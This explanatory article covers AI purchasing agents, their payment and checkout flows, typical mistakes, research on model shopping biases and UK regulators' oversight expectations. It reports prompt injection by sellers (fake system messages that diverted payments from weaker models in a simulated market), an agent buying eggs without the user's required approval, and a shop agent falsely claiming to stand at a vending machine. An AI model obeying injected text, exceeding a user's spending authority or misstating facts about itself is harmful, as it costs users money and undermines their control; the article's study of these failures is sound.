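# Human oversight, runtime guardrails and remedies for AI agents that make purchases

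## How an AI agent makes a purchase

A purchasing agent is an AI system that can choose a product, place the order and start the payment for someone. Earlier AI shopping tools found and compared products, but the shopper then went to a website and paid. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic released systems that also complete the checkout. The industry calls this agentic commerce. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post by Munday on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes it as AI systems acting for users to find products, negotiate purchases and execute payments.

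AI agents can spend other people's money wrongly, so regulators and practitioners ask three things of deployers, the businesses that put agents into use, whether or not they built the underlying models. The first is continuous human oversight, which means that people should be able to follow what an agent does, step in and correct it for as long as it is in use. The second is guardrails, which are checks outside the model's own judgement that should be able to block or change an action before it takes effect. The third is remediation, which means that when a purchase goes wrong, someone should reverse it, compensate the user and fix the cause. How well these measures can work depends on how a purchase runs and who can still halt it at each point.

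### What makes it an agent

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that agents sense, decide and act. This separates them from chatbots, which mainly generate replies, and from traditional automation, which follows rules written beforehand. For example, a chatbot can recommend a brand of washing powder, but the user has to buy it. A subscription buys the powder automatically, but the product and the interval stay as they were when the user signed up. A fixed reordering rule ("buy another box when the price falls to £8") adds a condition but leaves the software nothing to decide. A purchasing agent receives a goal, such as keeping the cupboard stocked cheaply, and works out which powder to buy, from which shop, and when.

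Some real products are hard to classify. With Amazon's Auto Buy, a shopper tells the company's AI assistant to buy a particular pair of headphones when they reach a set price. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes a test of the feature in which the shopper ticks a consent box once, the assistant orders if the price is reached, and the shopper has 24 hours to cancel before the item ships. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *When AI Clicks “Pay”*, places such price triggers in a "semi-agentic" tier, between assisted shopping, where the user approves every payment, and autonomous agents, which receive goals and find transactions to meet them. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, uses a stricter definition, under which a genuine agent chooses its own approach and tools and judges for itself when to ask a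 person. By that standard, Auto Buy is closer to a reordering rule with a conversational interface.

### One purchase from start to finish

Ana, an invented user, lets her agent spend £100 a month on household goods and requires it to ask before any purchase above £40. Her standing permission is a mandate, which is the authority a user gives an agent in advance, with its scope, limits, duration and means of withdrawal. She messages the agent that her dishwasher tablets are running out and that her area has hard water.

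The agent's software combines her message with the mandate, her address and perhaps notes on past orders, and passes the text to a model. The model then produces a continuation of that text. Running a trained model on new input to get an output is called inference. The model's internal numbers, which developers adjust during training on large amounts of data, normally stay fixed during inference. One purchase takes many inference runs because the model cannot open a web page or press a button by itself. It can only write a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. The software carries out the request and returns the result as more text for the model to process.

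The agent's first calls are searches. The results come from product feeds, shop listings and review pages, all written by other people, some of whom stand to gain from what the agent buys. The model compares packs on price, size, delivery date and suitability for hard water, which Ana had mentioned, and chooses one at £18. Given the same request next month, it might choose another. Munday points out that payment systems give the same result for the same input, whereas agents rely on probabilistic outputs and may phrase a request differently, take another path or retry in unexpected ways.

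In 2026 Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many merchants, opened three checkout tools to agents working in a buyer's browser (The Paypers, *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*). An agent inspects the checkout with get_checkout, changes details such as the address or delivery option with update_checkout, and places the order with complete_checkout once the buyer has authorised it. Only complete_checkout commits the buyer to the purchase, so a check meant to prevent a purchase has to act before that call goes through.

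The agent also needs a way to pay, and current wallets avoid giving it Ana's card number. In Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe, the agent files a spend request. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the request must state an amount and a written explanation, plus the merchant's name and web address if the agent wants a one-time card. Ana then has 30 minutes to approve or deny the request with a biometric check. Link warns in its help pages that she is approving only the amount and remains responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product.

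OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet involves the user more. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that she reviews the items, the total and the card, then authorises the payment with Face ID or a fingerprint, and that each approval creates a record of what she authorised. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the payment is charged to her real card. Under Ana's mandate, the agent could buy the £18 tablets without this approval but would have to wait for her answer before buying a £46 bulk pack.

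After Ana approves the purchase, the merchant must also confirm it, as CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) notes. The bank or the merchant's fraud system may still decline the payment. Many retailers tuned their defences to stop automated checkouts, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes how those defences can flag a legitimate agent's order. If the order clears these checks, the merchant confirms, packs and ships it. The payment has usually gone through by the time the parcel arrives, and Ana may be the first person to check whether the tablets suit hard water.

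### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| User (Ana) | Her own instruction, whatever the agent shows her, the card statement, the parcel | A purchase that needs her approval; the whole mandate, by withdrawing it |
| Model provider (the company that supplies the model) | Text going into and out of the model, as far as its terms with the deployer allow | Kinds of request, by training the model to refuse them; a deployer's access |
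| Deployer | The fullest trail: instruction, searches, tool calls, results | Any tool call before it leaves; the agent itself |
| Merchant | The order, the delivery address, the substitute card number, sometimes a signal that an agent is ordering | The agent's access to the site; the order, until it ships |
| Payment service provider (here, Ana's bank or card issuer) | Amount, merchant, time, Ana's payment history | The payment |
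| Card network | Token, amount, merchant | The issue of a token; payments outside the token's limits |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is both model provider and deployer when its own agent does the shopping. A separate wallet company, such as Link, may also stand between the deployer and the bank. Munday holds that deployers keep legal responsibility for what an agent does, whichever companies fill the roles.

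Merchants can refuse AI agents or admit them on conditions. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its site in September 2026, and users who tried it saw a notice about unauthorised agents, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Walmart admits agents, but they receive no card data and may not change payment methods, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), and Walmart will block those that break its terms.

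A party that can stop a purchase may not know enough to judge it. Ana's bank can halt a £400 charge instantly, but it doesn't know that she mentioned hard water. The deployer is best placed to compare her words with the agent's proposed order, because its software holds both.

### Three places for a control

Suppose the deployer wants the agent to ask Ana before spending more than £40. The deployer can put this rule inside the model by relying on training that makes the model cautious with money and by writing the limit into the model's instructions. This takes little work and covers situations nobody foresaw. But because the model's output is probabilistic, an instruction makes the right behaviour likely, not certain.

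The inference layer can enforce the rule instead. This is the software around a running model that handles its inputs and outputs, including the actions it proposes. A few lines of ordinary code can read every checkout call, compare the total with £40 and hold the call until Ana replies, regardless of the model's reasoning. Another AI system can also do the checking. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* reports, citing the company's blog post, that a second agent called "Sentinel" must approve anything Meta's Muse sends to the internet.

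The payment layer (the cards, tokens, accounts and networks that move the money) can also enforce the limit. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes payment credentials with limits on amount, currency and merchant. If Ana's agent holds a card limited to £40 at one shop, a £46 payment fails even when both the model and the software around it have gone wrong.

The two limits in Ana's mandate are better enforced in different places. A card can enforce her £100 monthly cap exactly, whereas a model may lose track of the running total. The "household goods" limit is harder to enforce because a supermarket sells both bleach and wine, and a card that works there will normally pay for either, so enforcing it requires checking the items in the basket. Mills asks for controls around both the model and the system in which it operates, and Ana's limits show why a deployer would want both.

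### Five roles for the human

In a review, Mills sorts AI systems by what the person still has to do. Mills describes five roles for the person, ordered from least to most agent autonomy, and credits the scheme to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025). The review's examples come from finance; those below apply the roles to household shopping.

- **Operator.** The AI is a tool on demand. Ana asks what "phosphate-free" means on a label, then shops by herself.
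- **Collaborator.** Ana and the AI plan and act together. They draw up the month's shopping list, each adding and striking out items.
- **Consultant.** The AI leads and the human gives guidance. It works out how to move her regular shopping to a cheaper store and asks whether she minds own-brand products. The consultant is Ana, which is easy to get backwards.
- **Approver.** The AI fills the basket and takes it to the checkout, and Ana authorises the payment.
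- **Observer.** The AI buys within limits she set earlier, and Ana looks over the log.

Ana's mandate gives her two of these roles. She is an observer for purchases up to £40 and an approver above that, so a £2 difference in the price of a mop can change her role. Mills expects firms in retail finance to work in roughly this way, with more automation for tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where the value is high or the outcome matters to the customer. Price is a crude measure of these things, since a £6 bottle of the wrong cleaning fluid can do more damage than £45 worth of paper towels.

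The observer's position raises the most concern in the review, because the human no longer makes each decision, and questions of consent, accountability, auditability and redress become harder. The review does not predict that every service will put the human in this position.

### The products in late 2026

Most purchasing agents on the market in early December 2026 still check with the user before every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), dated 13 November, promises a security check each time. The wallet is open to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. Muse users approve each total in the chat, according to Stripe, which handles Muse's payments. Anthropic's Claude Duet, in preview since 21 October, also buys with the user's approval. Amazon's Auto Buy is less strict. Engadget's *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price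 drop alerts and auto-buy feature* explains that, for eligible Prime members in the United States, it charges the default payment method when the price hits the target. Walmart's Agent Profiles, announced in October, let customers either approve each purchase or allow an agent to buy alone up to a cap such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may ask for further approval even within the cap, according to MediaNews. Google's Gemini takes an item, a budget and a list of shops. TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini* describes a new page where users can follow each open task, though they have to return to Gemini to cancel one.

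These arrangements may not last. OpenAI launched an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, in September 2025, but later let merchants use their own checkouts and turned to product discovery. It told merchants and users that the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted, according to Payments Dive. OpenAI then returned to payments with the wallet.

AI agents' performance and use are modest so far. PYMNTS tried three purchases with Muse, and none went through. Reordering the same toilet paper directly on Amazon took less than 30 seconds. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which 31% of respondents said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without their reviewing it first,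 and 67% said they were unlikely to.

Ana, who pays in pounds, would have few options. ChatGPT Wallet needs a US-issued card, and Meta offers Muse only in the United States and Canada. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* quotes a Google help page that includes eligible UK merchants in one sentence about checkout in its AI search but omits them from another. Walmart's spending cap is closest to her mandate. OpenAI expects to offer something similar eventually, letting users set spending limits, product categories or time periods and approve purchases in advance.

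## The mistakes purchasing agents make

Whether a purchase counts as a mistake depends on what the user wanted, what the user authorised and what the agent did. Usually these match, as when Ana asks for dishwasher tablets and gets the right ones. But an agent can exceed its authority and still please its user, or respect every limit yet buy something useless.

An agent makes an error when it goes beyond what the user authorised, or when it fails to do what the user wanted and could have found out what that was. It is not an error to miss a fact that nobody has given the agent or published, because the agent cannot act on it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that reads everything a resort's rate page shows and still cannot tell whether a three-night stay fits its budget. The resort is at fault for the missing information, but the agent makes an error if it books anyway, because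 it could have checked with its user first.

### Five cases

Suppose that Ana's agent, under the same mandate (£100 a month, with her approval above £40), makes these five purchases in different months.

| Case | What the agent did | Did Ana want it? | Was it within her limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bought a £60 blender without asking | Perhaps | No |
| B | Bought £35 ink that does not fit the printer she named | No | Yes |
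| C | Ordered brand-name toothbrush heads for £22; the seller sent counterfeits | She wanted what the agent ordered | Yes |
| D | Paid £38 for a water filter that costs £32 elsewhere, misled by text on the seller's page | The filter, but not at that price | Yes |
| E | Guessed a size when she asked for "the usual bin bags", having bought two sizes before | Unclear without asking her | Yes |

Case A is an error even if Ana likes the blender, because she had reserved that decision for herself. It is also easy to detect, since software only has to compare 60 with 40. But a seller's terms can make it less clear whether a customer authorised a purchase. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* describes terms under which the American retailer Target treats everything a customer's authorised agent buys as authorised by the customer, without guaranteeing that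 the agent will act "exactly as you intend".

In case C the agent did its job. It found the right product at a normal price in a shop with good reviews, and a careful human would have ordered it from the same page. The seller caused the harm, and no change to the agent will stop a seller from posting fakes. The agent would have made a mistake if the toothbrush heads had cost a third of the usual price in a shop that had opened the week before, because it would have ignored a warning. It is less clear who is responsible to Ana, and Downes makes the same point in *I'm a consumer rights expert* about AI tools that direct shoppers to fraudulent retailers.

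Case B is the hardest to catch. The ink costs less than the approval threshold, fits the monthly cap and is an ordinary household purchase. The shop is genuine, the price is fair, and the payment looks normal to Ana's bank. Any check on amounts, merchants or product categories will pass it. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the cartridge's compatibility list with the printer Ana named, which the agent has just done incorrectly. Ana will probably find out when she opens the packet, perhaps weeks later.

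Case D also stays within the limits, but checking other shops' prices can reveal the mistake. The misleading text might be an ordinary sales claim or a prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow someone other than its user. In both cases, the agent was trying to serve Ana. A deployer could instead build an agent to favour the sellers that pay the deployer most, a risk that *Agentic AI and consumers* lists separately from errors.

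Case E begins with Ana's own words. Guessing is sometimes acceptable, since an agent that asked about everything would save her no time, and the wrong bin bags cost little. Guessing is a mistake when a question would have taken her little time and a wrong guess could cost her a lot.

### Two simulated markets

Much of what researchers know about how AI buyers choose comes from two 2025 experiments. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project of Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as flautas at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

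The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. V is the value to the customer of having the whole need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 if anything is missing. A partly right order therefore counts as worthless, which suits some purchases better than others. This is accurate in case B, where the ink does not fit, so F is 0 and Ana's utility is minus £35.

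In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied only how agents choose among listed products. They built a mock shop that showed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they randomly shuffled the listings' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges 500 times. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to pick one product for a typical person. Because the shuffling was random, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected the choice.

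They also set some tests with only one right answer. When the instructions named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost never failed. They did worse when they had to notice for themselves that one listing was better. When listings differed only slightly in price and were otherwise identical, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one listing had a rating just 0.1 higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 missed it in roughly 16% of trials and the older GPT-4o in 71.7%. Bigger gaps reduced the errors. So these models were better at keeping to the user's stated limits than at finding the best purchase within them, which is where cases B and D occur.

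### Position on the page

All three models favoured the top row of the mock shop. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product an estimated 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved up a row could roughly double its price without losing sales.

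Telling the models to ignore position or replacing the web page with a plain ranked list made little difference, so the bias did not come from how the models read the image of the page. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top. A deployer that tests its agent once and then accepts a model update may therefore be running an agent with different biases from the one it tested.

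Newer evidence is more encouraging. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among two or three hotels, using profiles of 179 real hotels in New York, and presented every choice in two orders. Five small models, each with at most about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took the first option 88% to 100% of the time, whichever hotel it was. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves, although some still leaned mildly towards one position. This suggests that a deployer can avoid the worst of the bias by not using a very small model, but the test is easier than choosing from a page of eight products, so it does not prove that the larger bias seen there has gone.

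The 23 models weighed price and quality differently. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at $393. Models from the same family also differed. For one extra point of review score, GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more a night, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, because the models had no instructions about which to prefer. But this is a less visible form of case E. Most instructions don't specify how to balance price and quality, so the model uses its own default, and a deployer that switches to a smaller model to save money may change that default without telling anyone.

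### The first offer

In the Magentic market, the order of search results had little effect on the better models, but every model took the first offer it received far more often than later ones. The first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

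This costs the user nothing if the first offer is as good as the others. But if a slower shop would have sold Ana the same filter for £32, she overpays as in case D, though nobody has deceived the agent. Sellers would also learn that a fast reply earns more than a low price.

Customers did worse when their agents received longer lists of search results. When searches returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably worsened its result.) Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. The researchers suspect that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, and that agents accept their offers because those offers arrive early.

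They also think that the design of their market contributed to the losses from longer lists, and it could also have contributed to the preference for first offers. If software held back all offers until a deadline and then showed them to the model together, there would be no first offer to take. Kireyev's hotels appeared side by side, so the hotel results do not show whether newer models still take the first offer when offers arrive one at a time. The evidence for that preference comes from models that their makers have since replaced.

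### What sellers write

Sellers can influence an AI buyer without lying. Allouah and colleagues asked a second model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The change had no significant effect in three quarters of the trials, but in the rest it could be large. One phone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Badges also affected the choice. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, while an "Overall Pick" badge raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model.

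Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this kind of influence in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is what the sentence is worth to the seller. Over 113,472 trials, six of the added sentences looked equally strong when prices were equal, with the model choosing the product at least 95% of the time for each, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price.

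In case D, Ana's agent paid £6 too much on a £32 filter, a premium of just under 19%. A single sentence of the most persuasive kind in the product description could account for the whole premium. One of the most effective was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", tested against a rival product described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences give the same information, so a model that pays more for the first is paying for wording. Other claims are harder to judge. If 10,000 customers really chose a product, that is some evidence of quality, and a sensible human might pay extra for it too. The full set of sentences was tested only on GPT-4o, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

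Bansal and colleagues tested agents against dishonest restaurants. Some restaurants claimed false awards, invented thousands of happy customers or warned of food poisoning at rivals. Others used prompt injection, such as a fake system message ordering agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the more aggressive injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used injections. Better models were clearly harder to fool, but these attacks were crude, fixed in advance and easy for a human reader to recognise. A seller with money at stake could keep rewriting the text until it worked.

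### Harder errands for newer models

In November 2026 Visa, which sells payment services for AI agents, published a test of 22 models from 12 laboratories. Each model had three attempts at 15 shopping errands, in which a simulated customer did not state important needs. One customer wanted a television and mentioned a brand that a relative liked, but did not mention the budget or which video format the family's recordings required. The model had to find out the missing needs, then buy something suitable or decline to buy.

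The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs by asking questions passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Models often failed to repeat a success, and passed all three attempts at an errand only 34.2% of the time.

More than half of the failed runs (54%), or about 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. These are cases B and E, in which the order was completed with no outward sign of trouble. Both figures include purchases counted as failures because the model had not asked enough questions, even if the product might have been suitable. This is a fair way to grade the model's shopping method, but it overstates how many customers would have been unhappy with their purchases.

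*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 trading tasks, 116 for buyers and the rest for sellers, and checked each step as well as the result. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 85.6%, which includes partial credit. It got full marks on 137 tasks. In the other 63, the main problem was most often evidence (28 tasks), such as a claim the model had not checked against the proper record, followed by execution (18), the choice itself (8) and authority (6).

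If household shopping follows the same pattern, a minority of mistakes will resemble case A, and more will begin as case B did, with the agent not opening the compatibility list. Checking the final order would miss some of these mistakes. Across all ten models, 99 of the 861 imperfect runs ended in the same state as a flawless run of the same task. An agent that guesses the right cartridge produces the same receipt as one that looks it up, but the guessing agent may be wrong next time.

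### Mistakes with real money

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 by having it run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, bought products as well as selling them. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to buy popular products from wholesalers and not to order far more than the vending machine could hold.

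Claudius, the AI agent that ran Anthropic's shop, lost money in its first phase. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It also told a customer that it was standing at the vending machine and described what it was wearing, as The Decoder had reported earlier. In a second phase, stronger models and better tools made the shop profitable, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it ran into legal problems. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. Claudius's best-known blunders were sales, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent buys the wrong thing. They show that persuasion can cost an agent's owner money, and that better models and tools reduce the losses but don't eliminate them.

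The best-documented mistaken purchase by a consumer's agent is a carton of eggs. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and access to his grocery delivery accounts. In under ten minutes it bought eggs for a total of $31 including delivery, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Fowler had asked for a search and had not approved a purchase, so this is case A. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required the user's approval, and that it was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

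CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a more expensive example, citing The New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman, a San Francisco technology start-up founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, the company behind the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. If that happened here, the incident resembles case E. If Heyneman had also set a spending limit, it would be case A as well. Lee said that agents could already do ordinary shopping, but that his company did not yet recommend using them for it.

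### Why nobody knows the everyday error rate

We can't tell from this evidence how often agent purchases go wrong in practice. Visa's 42.8% failure rate comes from errands that its researchers made difficult on purpose. Reordering the same toilet paper is much easier, so a realistic rate would depend on the mix of easy and difficult requests people make.

Several of the experiments, including the mock shop and the hotel test, show which options a model favours, not how often it makes mistakes. If eight mouse pads are equally good and nobody has stated a preference, choosing the one at the top left harms no one. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know what each user wanted and how much worse the chosen product was. They would also need a comparison with people, who also favour the top of the page and sometimes buy the wrong product. Allouah and colleagues left that comparison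 for later work.

The experiments also let the model decide alone, whereas most products on sale in late 2026 show the user each purchase before paying for it. That step should prevent most mistaken blender purchases. It may be less likely to catch the wrong ink cartridge, since Ana would have to notice one wrong digit in the cartridge number.

News reports have the opposite weakness. They describe real purchases, but journalists choose them because they are striking, and nobody knows how many uneventful orders there were for each one reported. Complaints are also a biased sample. Ana will notice a blender she did not order, but she may never learn that her water filter was £6 cheaper elsewhere. She will not send the filter back, so records of returns would miss that error too. To estimate the error rate, a deployer would have to take a random sample of all completed purchases and compare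 each with the user's original request, the other offers available on the day of purchase and the user's opinion some weeks after delivery.

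## What regulators mean by continuous human oversight

Regulators use the word "oversight" both for Ana approving a £46 order and for a deployer comparing a sample of finished purchases with what users asked for. They also use it for other things, and often don't say which they mean. On one reading, a deployer has to pay someone to look at every order, while on another, a manager with a monthly report might be enough.

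### Four activities with one name

The simplest form of oversight is approval, where a person must agree to a purchase before it goes through. In live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. In review, someone later examines a sample of purchases, along with complaints and returns, and has the agent changed if they find problems. Accountability means that a named person or firm is responsible for what the agent does, including purchases they have not checked.

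Each kind of oversight deals with different mistakes. Approval gives Ana a chance to refuse the £60 blender in case A. Live supervision might save her the extra £6 in case D, if the person watching knows what water filters cost. Through review, a deployer would learn that its agent keeps buying ink that doesn't fit, as in case B, or keeps using a shop that sends fakes, as in case C, but only after Ana has paid. Accountability doesn't directly prevent any purchase, but it gives Ana someone to complain to and gives the firm that must answer her a reason to carry out the other kinds of oversight properly.

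One product can offer several of these. Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, having previously limited it to North America. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), every purchase still needs the user's approval, but the user can let the agent do other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. The user can watch Muse working on the web and take over at any point. Muse also keeps a record of what it has done, what it plans to do next and every permission the user has approved. Ana could therefore approve, supervise and review Muse's work herself, but most regulators are more interested in what the business does.

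### The CMA's human in the loop

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. Its guidance of 9 March 2026, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers, for instance to answer queries, process refunds or recommend products. The CMA asks these businesses to have "a human in the loop, actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions.

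In the CMA's worked examples, a person reviews an AI agent's decisions after they have taken effect. In the refund example, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers and checks that its decisions reflect the kind of refund requested and the time limits and amounts that apply. In the customer service example, the reviewer looks at how the agent has answered different queries and at any complaints. A human in the loop normally means someone who must check or approve an action before it takes effect. That would require a shop's employee to confirm each refund its agent handles, and an employee of the deployer of Ana's agent to confirm each purchase of dishwasher tablets.

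The surrounding text also favours the milder reading. The CMA mentions the human in the loop under a heading about monitoring performance, after a request for regular checks and just before a sentence on the value of "regular human oversight". Someone who approved every decision would already have seen everything and would not need regular checks. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* likewise takes the CMA to expect regular human-led reviews. Still, the CMA chose a phrase with an established meaning, and "actively" suggests more than glancing at a report. The CMA does not say how often the reviews should happen or how many decisions they should cover. A cautious deployer could partly satisfy both readings by having staff approve unusual orders and review a sample of the rest.

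One of the CMA's examples is close to a purchasing agent. A deal-comparison business uses an agent that asks customers what they want, then finds and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects accurate results that match the customer's criteria. It also expects the business to disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results and what links the business has with suppliers. Someone experienced should regularly review the agent's responses, along with complaints and feedback. The CMA imagines the agent repeatedly including deals outside the customer's criteria, as in case B, but before anyone has paid.

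That agent only recommends, so each customer still approves her own purchase and the staff review is a second check. If Ana's agent places the order itself, the staff review becomes the only human check on the purchase of a £35 cartridge, and it happens after payment. The guidance does not specify whether the business would then have to do more.

The consumer law behind the guidance is binding, but the guidance is not, and a business commits no offence just by running an agent without a human in the loop. The CMA holds a business responsible for an agent as it would for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. Regular reviews would help a business find a breach before the CMA does.

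### Autonomy from continuous supervision

*Agentic AI and consumers*, a research paper the CMA published on the same day as the guidance, lists "a degree of autonomy from continuous human supervision" among the features that make AI agentic. Watching every search and click would remove part of what makes the system an agent, and most of Ana's reason for using one. Continuous oversight therefore cannot mean watching every step, but it can mean always being able to step in and having a duty to keep checking for as long as the agent is in use.

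The paper ends with a case study that shows where the CMA might draw the line between a degree of autonomy and complete autonomy. The agent, much like Ana's, monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases within limits that the user sets. The suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, human oversight of performance and complaints, audit logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. They combine approval for some actions with review and accountability for all.

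The agent in the case study also alerts Ana before high-impact or irreversible decisions. An alert is weaker than a confirmation because the agent goes ahead even if she is asleep and doesn't see it.

The CMA calls the case study illustrative and does not define "high-risk". Ana's £40 threshold would not be enough to define it, since it would let through a £12-a-month subscription with a two-year minimum term, which commits her to £288 and may be hard to undo.

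### What the FCA expects of financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates Ana's bank and card issuer, and would regulate a deployer whose agent carried out a financial activity that needs authorisation. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI testing schemes. It includes 20 short case studies and covers AI that firms build, buy or find embedded in other systems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The examples are illustrative and, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), create no new regulatory expectations.

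According to the National Law Review's summary, good practice includes ongoing monitoring, clear routes for escalating problems, trained oversight staff, and meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had deployed AI tools before settling how to govern them. When risks emerged, their staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions.

Escalation involves a person only when something triggers it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who may need a human adviser. A purchasing agent's software could similarly flag unusual orders, though it would probably miss the ink in case B.

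The FCA also considers that agentic systems need continuous, conditional assurance, according to The Paypers. Assurance is evidence that a system works as it should. This probably means that a firm should keep gathering evidence after launch, and should let the agent continue only while the results are good. Mondaq expects the FCA to ask firms who has day-to-day oversight of their models and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. These can be different people. For example, an operations manager might check the agent's payments every week and report to a director who is accountable for the agent but doesn't review its payments.

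The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November, the day Muse arrived in the UK. It sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and which controls will manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). A control can be automatic, so this doesn't necessarily require live supervision. A card limit, for example, works in real time with nobody watching. Human oversight is mainly the responsibility of senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their area, provide effective oversight and make sure that escalation arrangements match the risks.

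Ana's bank has to consider her agent even though another company runs it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do, and should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent.

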